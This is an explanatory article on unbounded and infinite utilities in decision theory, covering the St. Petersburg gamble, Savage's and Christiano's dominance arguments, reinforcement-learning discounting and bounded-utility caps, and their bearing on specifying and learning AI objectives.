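# Specifying, eliciting and learning objectives for AI agents with unbounded or infinite utilities

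## What are unbounded and infinite utilities?

A utility function gives each outcome a numerical score. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, uses these scores to compare options whose results are uncertain. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability, and the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. In most applications, every utility lies between a worst and a best value, and this calculation works without difficulty. Problems arise when there is no limit to how good outcomes can get (unbounded utility), or when one outcome is worth more than any finite multiple of another (infinite utility).

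The question matters for artificial intelligence because engineers also specify goals as scores. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) described utility functions, and equivalents such as reward and loss functions, as a central tool in most machine learning systems of the time. An agent that maximises such a score can face the same problems as the idealised gambler of decision theory.

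### Gambles, acts and expected utility

A gamble (also called a lottery or prospect) is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, where a state is some way things might be that the agent does not control. Betting ten dollars on heads and betting ten dollars on tails are different acts because they pay in different states, but they yield the same gamble if the coin is fair.

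The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore affect the decision, and any account of what utilities are has to explain where those sizes come from.

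### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the usual explanation in 1944. They started from preferences between gambles and asked when those preferences look as if the agent were maximising an expected utility. Their answer takes four axioms:

- Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
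- Continuity, also known as the Archimedean axiom. If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If the agent swaps one prize in a gamble for another that it likes at least as much, and leaves the chances and the other prizes alone, the gamble gets no worse.

According to the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent choosing among gambles on a finite set of outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if it can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

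All of the axioms can be disputed. The standard defence of Transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start, but less money. Independence has a well-known counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so under Independence the preference should not change. Continuity matters most for infinite utilities.

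The theorem also shows how to measure utility. Suppose someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then vary the chance of Cardiff in a gamble between the two until the person finds the gamble exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam had utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and all gambles would be ranked the same way. Utility is fixed only up to a choice of scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

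### Utilities with no cap

A large utility therefore means nothing by itself, because multiplying every utility by a million gives another function that represents the same preferences. "Unbounded" has to be a claim about the preferences, and one can state it without mentioning any particular number.

Take a bad outcome d and a better one b, and set their utilities at 0 and 1. Consider a gamble that yields some third outcome c with probability p and otherwise yields d. Its expected utility is p × u(c), so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed b exactly when u(c) is greater than 1/p. If the utilities stop at some cap M, then once p is below 1/M no outcome is good enough to justify the gamble. If they never stop, there is always such an outcome:

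For every probability p above zero, there is an outcome c such that the agent prefers "c with probability p, otherwise d" to b.

That is what it means for utility to be unbounded above. Utility can also be unbounded below, in which case, for any gain, there is an outcome bad enough that a chance p of it outweighs the gain. Either way, the set of outcomes must be infinite, because a finite set has a highest and a lowest utility.

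A planner who counts every additional happy life as equally valuable has an unbounded utility function, with n lives worth n units. The planner prefers a one-in-a-million chance of two million lives to one life for certain, and the same holds at longer odds with larger populations. Each of these outcomes has a finite utility, and the planner will trade any of them for any other at some odds. Ord (2025) uses this example in *Evaluating the Infinite* to show a drawback of bounded utility functions, which cannot give an extra happy life the same value however many others there are. The bound changes how the planner should rank even ordinary finite options that involve no paradox.

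### The St. Petersburg gamble

The second case concerns a gamble rather than a single outcome. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713. It is called the St. Petersburg paradox because his cousin Daniel discussed it in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy in 1738. Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2^n. The modern version measures the prize in units of utility rather than money, because a second million dollars is usually worth less than the first.

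Heads on the first flip has probability 1/2 and pays 2, which contributes 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the expected utility. Heads first on the second flip contributes 1/4 × 4 = 1, on the third 1/8 × 8 = 1, and so on:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows past every finite number, so the expected utility is infinite. Every prize is finite, however, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses, and the player wins at most 4 with probability 3/4. The expected utility grows very slowly as more flips are allowed. If the game stops after twenty flips and pays nothing when no heads has appeared, the expected utility is only 20, and one unit of that comes from a prize of 1,048,576 that the player has about one chance in a million of winning.

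Unbounded utility is necessary for an infinite expectation, but it is not sufficient. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, which has no upper limit. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) nevertheless gives the expected utility of the dollar version of the game as 2 ln 2, about 1.39, which is the utility of four dollars. The expectation is finite because each doubling of the prize adds only a constant amount of utility, while the probability of winning it halves. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that this result depends on the prizes. If they are raised until their utilities are again 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expectation is again infinite. Such prizes always exist when the utility function is unbounded.

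Capping utility does close the gap. Gabriel Cramér suggested a cap in 1728, arguing that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible man than ten million. Suppose utility stops rising at 2^m. The first m terms of the sum still contribute 1 each, and all the longer runs together contribute 2^m × 1/2^m = 1, so the game is worth m + 1. With a cap of 2^24, or nearly seventeen million, the game is worth 25.

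The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not cap utility if each gamble has finitely many prizes. The planner who scores n lives at n satisfies all four axioms on such gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the axioms do impose a cap, because Continuity rules out any prize of infinite value. Continuity does rule out such prizes, but the planner's utilities are all finite and still have no upper limit. A commenter in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes essentially the same point, that some preferences over finite mixtures fit the axioms and correspond only to an unbounded utility function. The commenter also thinks unbounded utilities are tolerable if extreme outcomes are improbable enough.

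The axioms require utilities to be bounded only if the agent must also rank gambles with infinitely many prizes. If utilities are unbounded, one can then build a St. Petersburg gamble from outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. An agent that values this gamble by its expectation will prefer any chance of playing it, however small, to any certain outcome. So no mixture of the gamble and a bad outcome is exactly as good as a middling outcome, which violates Continuity. Unbounded utilities also conflict with dominance, the principle that an option better in every case is better overall.

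### Outcomes infinitely better than others

In the third case, any chance of one outcome, however small, outweighs another outcome. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, gives the example of a patient who will die within weeks unless an operation succeeds. If it succeeds, the patient will have a long and happy life, but if it fails, the patient will die on the operating table, which is slightly worse than living a few more weeks. Under Continuity, there is some probability of success at which the patient is indifferent, and below it the patient should refuse. Lehmann imagines a patient who would accept the operation at any probability of success above zero, because losing a few weeks is insignificant compared with the life that might be won. He claims only that nobody can dismiss this preference outright as irrational, not that everyone should share it. Pascal's wager is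 similar, because any chance of eternal bliss outweighs every worldly consideration.

By definition, an agent with unbounded utility has, for every probability p, some outcome good enough to justify the gamble. A smaller p may require a better outcome for this agent, whereas for Lehmann's patient a single outcome is good enough for every p.

Utilities can be infinite without being unbounded. Lehmann shows this using an argument from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought that utilities should be bounded. If they were not, then for any probability, say one in a billion, there would be some prize so good that a sane person would give up a long and happy life for a one-in-a-billion chance of it, with death otherwise. Aumann found this very unreasonable, and Lehmann finds the argument convincing. But it applies only if there are prizes far better than a long and happy life. If such a life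 is infinitely better than death and nothing is better still, then no prize is worth risking it for, and Aumann's objection does not apply.

Lehmann works with nonstandard numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite quantities and infinitesimal ones, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In his system, multiplying all utilities by the same positive constant doesn't change any preference. So instead of giving the long life an infinite utility and the two kinds of death finite utilities, one can give the long life a utility of 1 and the deaths infinitesimal utilities. Every utility then lies between 0 and 1, so the preferences are bounded, but the long life is still infinitely better than either death. The happy-life planner is the reverse case, with no best outcome and no outcome infinitely better than another.

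A separate question is how many people have preferences like the patient's. Many would say that no chance of winning ten dollars could justify any risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a minuscule risk of being killed by a car. This is good evidence against an infinite gap in value between life and small sums of money. It doesn't count against the preferences of Lehmann's patient, because the patient never has to give up any chance of the long life for something smaller.

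Putting ∞ into the ordinary expected-utility formula is a poor way to represent such preferences. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) lists several coin flips that give infinite utility on heads. On tails, one gives nothing, one gives 10,000, and one loses 10,000. Half of infinity is infinity, and adding a finite amount leaves it infinite, so the formula ranks all three equally, although they plainly differ. If tails brings infinite disutility, the result is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, even when the good result has a probability of 0.9 and the bad one 0.1. Lehmann's system also loses some distinctions. A patient who follows it is indifferent between two operations with the same chance of success, even if failure means immediate death in one and a few more weeks of life in the other. A strictly ranked list of goals would keep that difference as a tie-breaker.

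An infinitely good outcome also differs from a gamble with an infinite expected value, although both are usually written as ∞. Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagine an agent who owns something worth more than every finite amount of money. The agent should not exchange it for the St. Petersburg gamble, because the gamble is certain to pay a finite amount. Ord reaches the same ranking using infinite numbers of different sizes, though the size he assigns to the gamble depends on the order in which one adds its terms.

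### Rewards, discounting and returns

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward at each step. The agent's objective is the return, the total of its rewards over time. Designers usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by g^t, where g is between 0 and 1.

Suppose that no reward exceeds R. The best conceivable run earns R at every step, and its return is

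S = R + gR + g²R + g³R + …

Multiplying S by g gives the same series without its first term, so S − gS = R and S = R/(1 − g). With R = 1, the return cannot exceed 100 if g = 0.99, or 1,000 if g = 0.999. If the rewards also never fall below −R, the return never falls below −R/(1 − g). The expected return is then finite in every environment, because an average of numbers between two limits also lies between them. Such an agent therefore cannot face a St. Petersburg gamble, or a prize infinitely better than the rest.

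The guarantee needs both the cap and the discount. Without a cap, a single reward can be a St. Petersburg prize, whose expectation stays infinite when multiplied by a fixed discount factor. Uncapped rewards can also grow as fast as the discount shrinks them. If the reward at step t is 1/g^t, each step adds exactly 1 to the return, which then grows without limit.

Dropping the discount while keeping the cap can produce all three of the cases above, even with a reward of 1 per step. If every run ends eventually but there is no longest run, each return is finite but returns have no cap. If the expected length of the run is also infinite, so is the expected return, although every return is still finite. Ord notes that this can happen under ordinary assumptions. A process with a constant chance h of ending in each period lasts about 1/h periods on average. If the agent regards all values of h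 from zero up to some limit as equally likely, the expected duration is infinite, because the average of 1/h over that range diverges. Finally, if the run might never end, any chance of an endless run outweighs every finite total. Endless runs are also hard to compare with each other. Ord points out that a stream of 1s and a stream of 2s both sum to infinity, although the second is better at every moment.

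However, discounting can misrepresent what a designer wants. With g = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of the same reward now, even if the designer cares equally about both moments. Ord objects to bounded utility and discounting because theorists adopt them to handle infinite cases, but they also change the ranking of finite ones.

### Stated and inferred objectives

When a designer states the objective, the specification includes R and g, so anyone can calculate the limit on returns before the agent acts. That limit may still be a poor match for what the designer wanted.

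Many systems instead learn the objective from people's choices or from their comparisons between pairs of outputs. The learner then has a finite set of answers, on a scale with no natural unit, from people who may break the axioms in the way Allais described. Suppose it questions the happy-life planner about gambles involving up to 1,000 lives. Every answer fits a utility function that assigns n to n lives, but also one that does so only up to 1,000 lives and stays flat after that. These functions disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of ten billion lives is better than 1,000 lives for certain. The gamble's expected utility is 10,000 under the first function and 0.001 under the second, so an agent would accept it only if it had learned the first. The planner's answers can't show which function is right, and the learner will act on whichever one its programmers' choice of functional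 form happened to favour.

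## Why does dominance reasoning conflict with unbounded utilities?

By dominance, one job is better than another if it pays more in both a boom and a slump and the two are otherwise alike. An agent with unbounded utilities can follow this principle whenever the number of cases is finite. The St. Petersburg gamble has infinitely many cases, because the first heads can come on any flip. No agent can have unbounded utilities, rank every gamble, and obey dominance across infinitely many cases.

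### What the finite theorems leave open

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utilities on gambles with finitely many prizes, but they imply little about gambles with infinitely many. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, a post on LessWrong, constructs an agent that satisfies all four axioms and gives every outcome utility 0, yet gives utility 1 to some gamble with infinitely many prizes. Each axiom involves mixtures of only a few gambles at a time, and no finite mixture of outcomes produces the infinite gamble, so the axioms don't tie its utility to the utilities of its prizes.

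Such an agent would pay for a gamble whose every prize it considers worthless. To exclude it, we need a further axiom that connects an infinite gamble to its prizes. Dominance is a more modest axiom than requiring the agent to maximise expected utility over infinite gambles too, because dominance does not involve expectations. The expected utility requirement would immediately force utilities to be bounded, since the St. Petersburg gamble has no finite expectation.

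### Savage's seventh postulate

Leonard Savage used a form of dominance for this purpose in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He derived the agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences between acts. His first six postulates lead to expected utility for acts with finitely many outcomes, and the seventh, P7, extends this to acts with infinitely many. Roughly, if act f is at least as good as every outcome that act g might yield, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds with "at most as good", and both versions hold conditional on any event.

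Savage did not mean to restrict utilities. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) reports that Peter Fishburn and Savage discovered only later that Savage's postulates force utility to be bounded. Kenneth Arrow found the same for a similar system.

Suppose that utilities have no upper limit and that some outcomes have utilities 0, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Savage's system includes every way of assigning outcomes to states, and has fine enough divisions of states to produce any probability. It therefore includes a St. Petersburg act f, which yields utility 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on.

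1. The act f is better than any single outcome. Cut it off after n flips, paying 0 on all longer runs, and its expected utility is n. The full act agrees with this version up to flip n and pays more than 0 afterwards, so by P7 it is at least as good. Since n can be as large as we like, f beats every outcome.
2. Let f+ be the same act, except that it pays 4 instead of 2 when the first flip is heads. The two acts differ only in that case, and f+ pays more there, so f+ is better than f.
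3. Every outcome of f+ has a finite utility, so f is better than each of them. By P7, f is at least as good as f+.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so utilities must have a limit. A mirror-image argument gives a lower limit.

Most commentators blamed P7, or the continuity postulate P6. Wakker instead blamed the requirement that the agent have a complete ranking of all acts, including those with infinite or undefined expectations. He knew of no sensible complete ranking of those. His theorem keeps Savage's other postulates, with P7 in a form that is equivalent in Savage's own setting, but it applies to a smaller set of acts. The set must include every act with finitely many outcomes, and it can include many others if they meet two conditions:

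- Each act in the set is exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes.
- If an act is better than some act with finitely many outcomes, it stays better when we lower its best outcomes to a high enough ceiling. A matching condition covers its worst outcomes.

An agent that satisfies all this maximises expected utility, and its utility function can be unbounded. For example, it can rank acts whose utilities follow a normal distribution, which has no largest or smallest value. It does not have to rank the St. Petersburg act, which is better than every act with finitely many outcomes and so not exactly as good as any of them. The three-step argument therefore does not apply. Eighteen years earlier, *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gave axioms with a similar effect for gambles. They allow infinitely many prizes without forcing utility to be bounded, and under them every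 gamble the agent ranks has a finite expected utility.

### A gamble that is better than itself

Savage's postulates are numerous, and one might hope to escape by adjusting a technical one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a proof that makes this look unlikely. It doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. It needs only three assumptions:

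- Antisymmetry. The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities. There is a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of other outcomes. The agent would rather flip a coin between the baseline and the next outcome in the sequence than have the current one for certain. It also prefers a coin flip between the baseline and the first outcome to the baseline.
- Dominance. Take an infinite list of gambles and replace each one with a better gamble. Mixing the new list is then better than mixing the old list with the same probabilities.

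Suppose the baseline has utility 0 and the other outcomes have utilities equal to the powers of three: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A coin flip between 0 and 3^(k+1) has an expected utility of 1.5 × 3^k, so it is better than getting 3^k for certain. A gamble G has the chances below, and we replace each of its prizes with the corresponding coin flip.

| Prize in G | Chance | Replacement | Expected utility of replacement |
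|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | coin flip between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | coin flip between 0 and 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | coin flip between 0 and 9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1/16 | coin flip between 0 and 27 | 13.5 |
| … | … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new gamble is better than G. But the new gamble gives each payoff the same chance as G does. Each coin flip has a 1/2 chance of yielding 0, so the overall chance of 0 is 1/2. The only way to get 1 is to win the flip in the top row, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The only way to get 3 is to win the flip in the second row, which has a chance of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The chance of 9 is 1/16, and so on down the table. The new gamble is therefore G, so Dominance implies that G is better than G, which Antisymmetry forbids.

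The same argument works if utilities rise by only 1% per step instead of tripling. We can replace each prize with a 99.5% chance of the next one and a 0.5% chance of the baseline, which is worth about 0.5% more than the original prize. If each prize in the gamble is 99.5% as likely as the one before, these replacements produce the same gamble we started with.

An agent could avoid the contradiction by treating all gambles with infinite expectations as equally good. It would then be indifferent between G and the improved version, which violates Dominance. It would also be indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of playing the St. Petersburg game, even if it faced a billion years of torture otherwise. Other decision rules compare such gambles more finely, but none can satisfy Dominance for every gamble if utilities are unbounded.

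### Weaker premises

Someone might accept unbounded utilities and reject this version of Dominance as too demanding. Christiano's later proofs use weaker versions.

One of them requires only that mixtures get no worse when each component is replaced by something at least as good. It also assumes Transitivity and a premise about two-way mixtures: if B is better than A, a gamble between them is better than A and worse than B. Let H be a gamble that pays 0 with probability 1/9, 1 with probability 8/27, 3 with probability 16/81, and so on, with each prize after 1 being two-thirds as likely as the one before. Let G be a 3/4 chance of H and a 1/4 chance of 0. G should be worse than H, because H is better than 0.

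Multiplied out, G pays 0 with probability 1/3, 1 with probability 2/9, 3 with probability 4/27, 9 with probability 8/81, and so on. We can turn G into H using only changes that make it worse. First we pay 0 instead of 1, which raises the chance of 0 to 5/9. Then we pair each remaining chance of a prize with an equal chance of 0. This uses up 4/9 of the 5/9 and gives an 8/27 chance of a coin flip between 0 and 3, a 16/81 chance of a coin flip between 0 and 9, and so on. We replace the flip between 0 and 3 with a certain 1, the flip between 0 and 9 with a certain 3, and so on. The result pays 0 with probability 1/9, 1 with probability 8/27, 3 with probability 16/81, and so on, which is H. So G is at least as good as H, even though G is only a 3/4 chance of H and 0 otherwise.

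An even weaker dominance principle is enough to produce the conflict if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Most people who find unbounded utilities attractive would accept both. The happy-life planner, for example, would presumably count each miserable life as minus one. Dominance then only has to cover comparisons with a single fixed outcome. If every component of a mixture is at least as good as a given outcome, so is the mixture, and if every component is at most as good, the mixture is too. Consider a gamble that pays 1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on.

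We can pair the prizes starting with the first. Given that the prize is 1 or −3, 1 is twice as likely, so the expected utility is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. Given that the prize is 9 or −27, the expected utility is −3, and later pairs are worse. Every pair is worse than 0, so the gamble is no better than 0. We can also leave the first prize, 1, on its own and pair the rest. Given that the prize is −3 or 9, the expected utility is −2 + 3 = 1. Given that the prize is −27 or 81, the expected utility is 9, and later pairs are better. Every part is at least as good as 1, so the gamble is at least as good as 1. By Transitivity, 0 is at least as good as 1.

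Christiano also has a version that replaces dominance with a principle about indifference. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome and each component of a mixture, it should be indifferent between the outcome and the mixture. In this version, the prizes are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities as before, so each contributes +1/2 or −1/2 to the expectation. If we pair the prizes starting with the first, every pair is exactly as good as 0, so the whole gamble is too. But if we set the first prize aside and pair the others, the rest of the gamble is exactly as good as 0. The whole gamble is then a coin flip between 1 and something worth 0, so it should be better than 0. This version again needs Transitivity and the premise about two-way mixtures.

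### Trading one ticket for another

These proofs show that the preferences are inconsistent with principles that seem reasonable. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows what happens to someone who acts on these preferences. Lin values money linearly, however much she has. She owns ticket A to a St. Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. Someone across town offers her $100 and ticket B, for an identical game with a different coin, in exchange for ticket A. The round-trip taxi costs $50, so she would end up with the same kind of ticket and a $50 profit, and she sets out.

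On the doorstep, Lin learns that ticket B's first heads came on the fourth flip, so it pays $16. The exchange now offers $116 for ticket A. Lin values ticket A above every finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home, having spent $50 on the taxi.

Lin would have gone home after any other result too. Even if ticket B had paid a billion dollars, she would have preferred ticket A. Her strategy is therefore dominated, meaning that another strategy does better whatever happens. Staying at home would have left her with ticket A and $50 more. The story assumes that she prefers ticket B plus $50 to ticket A. If she doesn't, she must prefer ticket A plus $50 to ticket B, and the same argument applies with the tickets swapped.

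Foresight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the owner of ticket B plans to visit Lin, tell her how ticket A turned out, and then offer her ticket B in exchange for ticket A and $100. Lin can pay $50 to prevent the visit. She knows that once she hears the result, ticket A will be worth some finite sum to her, and she will pay the $100 to swap it for ticket B. Before the visit, that trade looks worse to her than keeping ticket A and paying $50, so she pays the $50. She could have let the visit go ahead and kept ticket A, which would have left her $50 better off in every case.

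Lin also has to reject good advice. If a friend with the same beliefs and preferences knows how ticket B turned out but can't tell her, the friend will advise her to keep ticket A, whatever the result. Lin knows this in advance and still prefers the exchange.

Russell and Isaacs trace these problems to a single principle, which they call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. It applies to any finite or infinite list of events, each with a positive probability, exactly one of which must happen. If option B is at least as good as option A given each event, B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better given at least one event, B is better overall. For finite lists, the principle is equivalent to Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, a central axiom of standard decision theory.

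Lin can't satisfy the infinite version of the principle. She prefers ticket B given any particular result for ticket A, so the principle requires her to prefer ticket B overall. But she also prefers ticket A given any particular result for ticket B, so it requires her to prefer ticket A overall.

Countable Independence is the corresponding principle for gambles. If each gamble on one list is at least as good as its counterpart on another, then a mixture of the first list is at least as good as a mixture of the second with the same probabilities. The first mixture is strictly better if any gamble with positive probability is better than its counterpart. This extends the von Neumann–Morgenstern Independence axiom from finite to infinite mixtures, and it implies Christiano's Dominance. Russell and Isaacs use it to give an even shorter proof. The St. Petersburg gamble is a mixture of its prizes,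 and it is also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same probabilities. Since the gamble is better than each of its prizes, the mixture of copies must be better than the mixture of prizes, but both are the same gamble.

### Infinite utilities can survive

Bounded utilities avoid all of these problems, but Russell and Isaacs deny that dominance requires utilities to be bounded. They show that Countable Independence excludes any endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. It still allows an infinitely good outcome.

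Their example is Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers whichever gamble gives her the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. The aquarium is therefore infinitely better for her than the park. Yet her gambles can't keep doubling in value, because neither probability can exceed 1. Going from some chance of the park to some chance of the aquarium is an infinite improvement, but it can happen only once.

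Russell and Isaacs generalise this result. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, they satisfy Countable Independence exactly when a list of bounded utilities, compared in order, can represent them. The list can be infinitely long but must have a first utility, so an agent can have an endless series of goals in which each is infinitely less important than the last, but not one in which each is infinitely more important. Countable dominance therefore excludes the happy-life planner but permits a patient like Lehmann's, provided that a few extra weeks of life still break ties.

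### Must an agent rank every gamble?

Each proof constructs an infinite gamble and assumes that the agent has preferences about it. Wakker rejected this assumption, and *Utility need not be bounded*, another LessWrong post, defends doing so by comparing utilities with areas under curves. Mathematicians define the area for simple functions, extend the definition as far as they can by taking limits, and accept that some functions have no area. For example, the sine function has no area over the whole real line, but nobody concludes from this that the real numbers must be bounded. The post proposes axioms that admit the St. Petersburg gamble only as a "second-class citizen" and exclude the version in which every other prize is negative.

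A commenter compared this to claiming to have beaten Arrow's theorem by excluding the elections that cause trouble. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can satisfy a certain set of reasonable conditions. The commenter argued that people do have preferences about strange gambles and will state them if asked. The post's author answered that those preferences can't satisfy Savage's axioms either, and that the new axioms exclude less than Savage's do. This is a good answer to someone who believes in bounded utilities because Savage's axioms imply them, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose between such gambles.

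Excluding gambles is less arbitrary in the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, because the world the agent faces determines which gambles exist. Savage's theory instead lets the agent combine any outcomes with any states. Utilities in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory are always finite but can be unbounded.

Mixing finitely many gambles with finite expectations produces another gamble with a finite expectation, and so does conditioning one on an event with positive probability. Countable dominance also holds among these gambles. If two infinite mixtures both have finite expectations, each expectation is a weighted sum of the components' expectations, so raising every component's expectation raises the sum. An agent that ranks only these gambles can therefore have unbounded utilities without violating dominance.

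The difficulty is that an infinite mixture of gambles in the set can fall outside it. In Ord's example of a process of uncertain length, an agent that values duration linearly can rank its options if it knows the chance that the process ends in each period, but not if it regards all chances down to zero as equally likely. The infinite expectation comes from the agent's own uncertainty, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to offer the gamble. Defenders of unbounded utilities therefore can't reply, as they often do to the St. Petersburg gamble, that nobody could cover the larger prizes.

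A stricter limit, allowing only gambles with finitely many prizes, runs into a similar problem. Christiano gives the example of a child who might later face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. The child's parents must then consider infinitely many outcomes when deciding how to raise the child. And if only finitely many outcomes are conceivable, one of them is the best, so utility is bounded.

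### Are infinitely many cases different?

The alternative is to keep the infinite gambles and restrict dominance to gambles with finitely many components. A mathematical reason for this restriction is that we can derive finite dominance from Independence and Transitivity by replacing one component at a time. Each replacement improves the gamble, and the last one gives us the new gamble. This derivation doesn't work for the infinite gambles in Christiano's proof because there is no last replacement.

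After replacing the first n prizes in the table, we have the original gamble G, except that a probability of 1/2^(n+1) has moved from a prize of 0 to a prize of 3^(n−1). After ten replacements, this is a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning 19,683 instead of 0, which is worth about 9.6. The total gain grows with each replacement, but it always depends on a single prize that becomes less and less likely. Once we have replaced every prize, the extra chance has disappeared and we are back at G. So the one-at-a-time argument shows an improvement after any finite number of replacements, but it gives no reason to think that replacing every prize is an improvement.

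Russell and Isaacs instead defend the finite principle on the grounds that people who violate it choose dominated strategies and pay to avoid information. Lin does both in the infinite case. Russell and Isaacs also consider it ordinary to learn the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers. Before someone looks out of a window, for example, no finite list covers everything they might see. Exempting gambles that are better than all of their own prizes would remove the formal contradiction, but Lin would still lose her taxi fare.

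Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that rational agents need not avoid dominated options in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs identify two separate arguments for this view. The first concerns agents who have infinitely many strategies, each dominated by another, and so must choose a dominated one. It doesn't apply to Lin, because no strategy dominates staying at home. The second is that each choice is reasonable when the agent makes it, and the earlier self can't control the later one. But this would also excuse people who choose dominated strategies when there are only finitely many outcomes, so anyone who accepts it loses a major reason to believe Savage's finite principle.

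Pruss (2022) describes a case in which dominance over infinitely many states seems to give an absurd answer even with bounded utilities. A spinner lands at random on a circle. Bet A pays according to where it lands, and bet B pays according to the point a fixed angle further round. The two bets seem equally good, because every point on the circle is equally likely. However, if repeated turns through that angle never lead back to the same point, we can assign payoffs so that bet B pays more wherever the spinner lands, and dominance then favours B.

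This is a serious problem for the claim that dominance holds over any infinite set of states, but it doesn't affect Russell and Isaacs's principle, which covers only lists of events with positive probabilities. Each point on the circle has probability zero. The payoffs are also so irregular that neither bet has an expected value. If the bets had expected values, they would have to be equal, even though bet B always pays more. Proving that such payoffs exist requires the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once, and Pruss suggests one could deny that anything could implement such payoffs.

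Russell and Isaacs have their own doubts about the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, because unbounded utilities are appealing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the extra life were long enough. Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with this. Bounded utilities, however, seem to have strange consequences. Vann McGee argued that they imply there is some date so remote that we should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find that preference weird, and adding further utilities to the list doesn't remove it. They still think the arguments for the principle are among the best in decision theory, but they say that it is reasonable to be suspicious of it and that they are not sure what to think.

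## Which decision rules still rank gambles without a finite expected value?

Some gambles with infinite expectations are easy to compare. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, describes one gamble that pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on, and another with the same probabilities and twice the prizes. Both have infinite expected utility, so the usual formula ranks them equally, but the second is clearly better. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but if utilities are unbounded, no rule can satisfy dominance over infinitely many cases for every gamble.

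### Capping the utility function

Utilities with an upper and a lower limit avoid the conflict with dominance, but they have a drawback when an agent is already close to a limit.

Suppose the happy-life planner's utility starts at 0, and each additional billion lives closes half of the remaining distance to a cap of 1. One billion lives have utility 0.5, two billion have 0.75, and ten billion have about 0.99902. Any number of further lives adds less than 0.001. The planner will therefore refuse to exchange ten billion lives for a 99.9% chance of a trillion trillion, because that gamble is worth at most 0.999.

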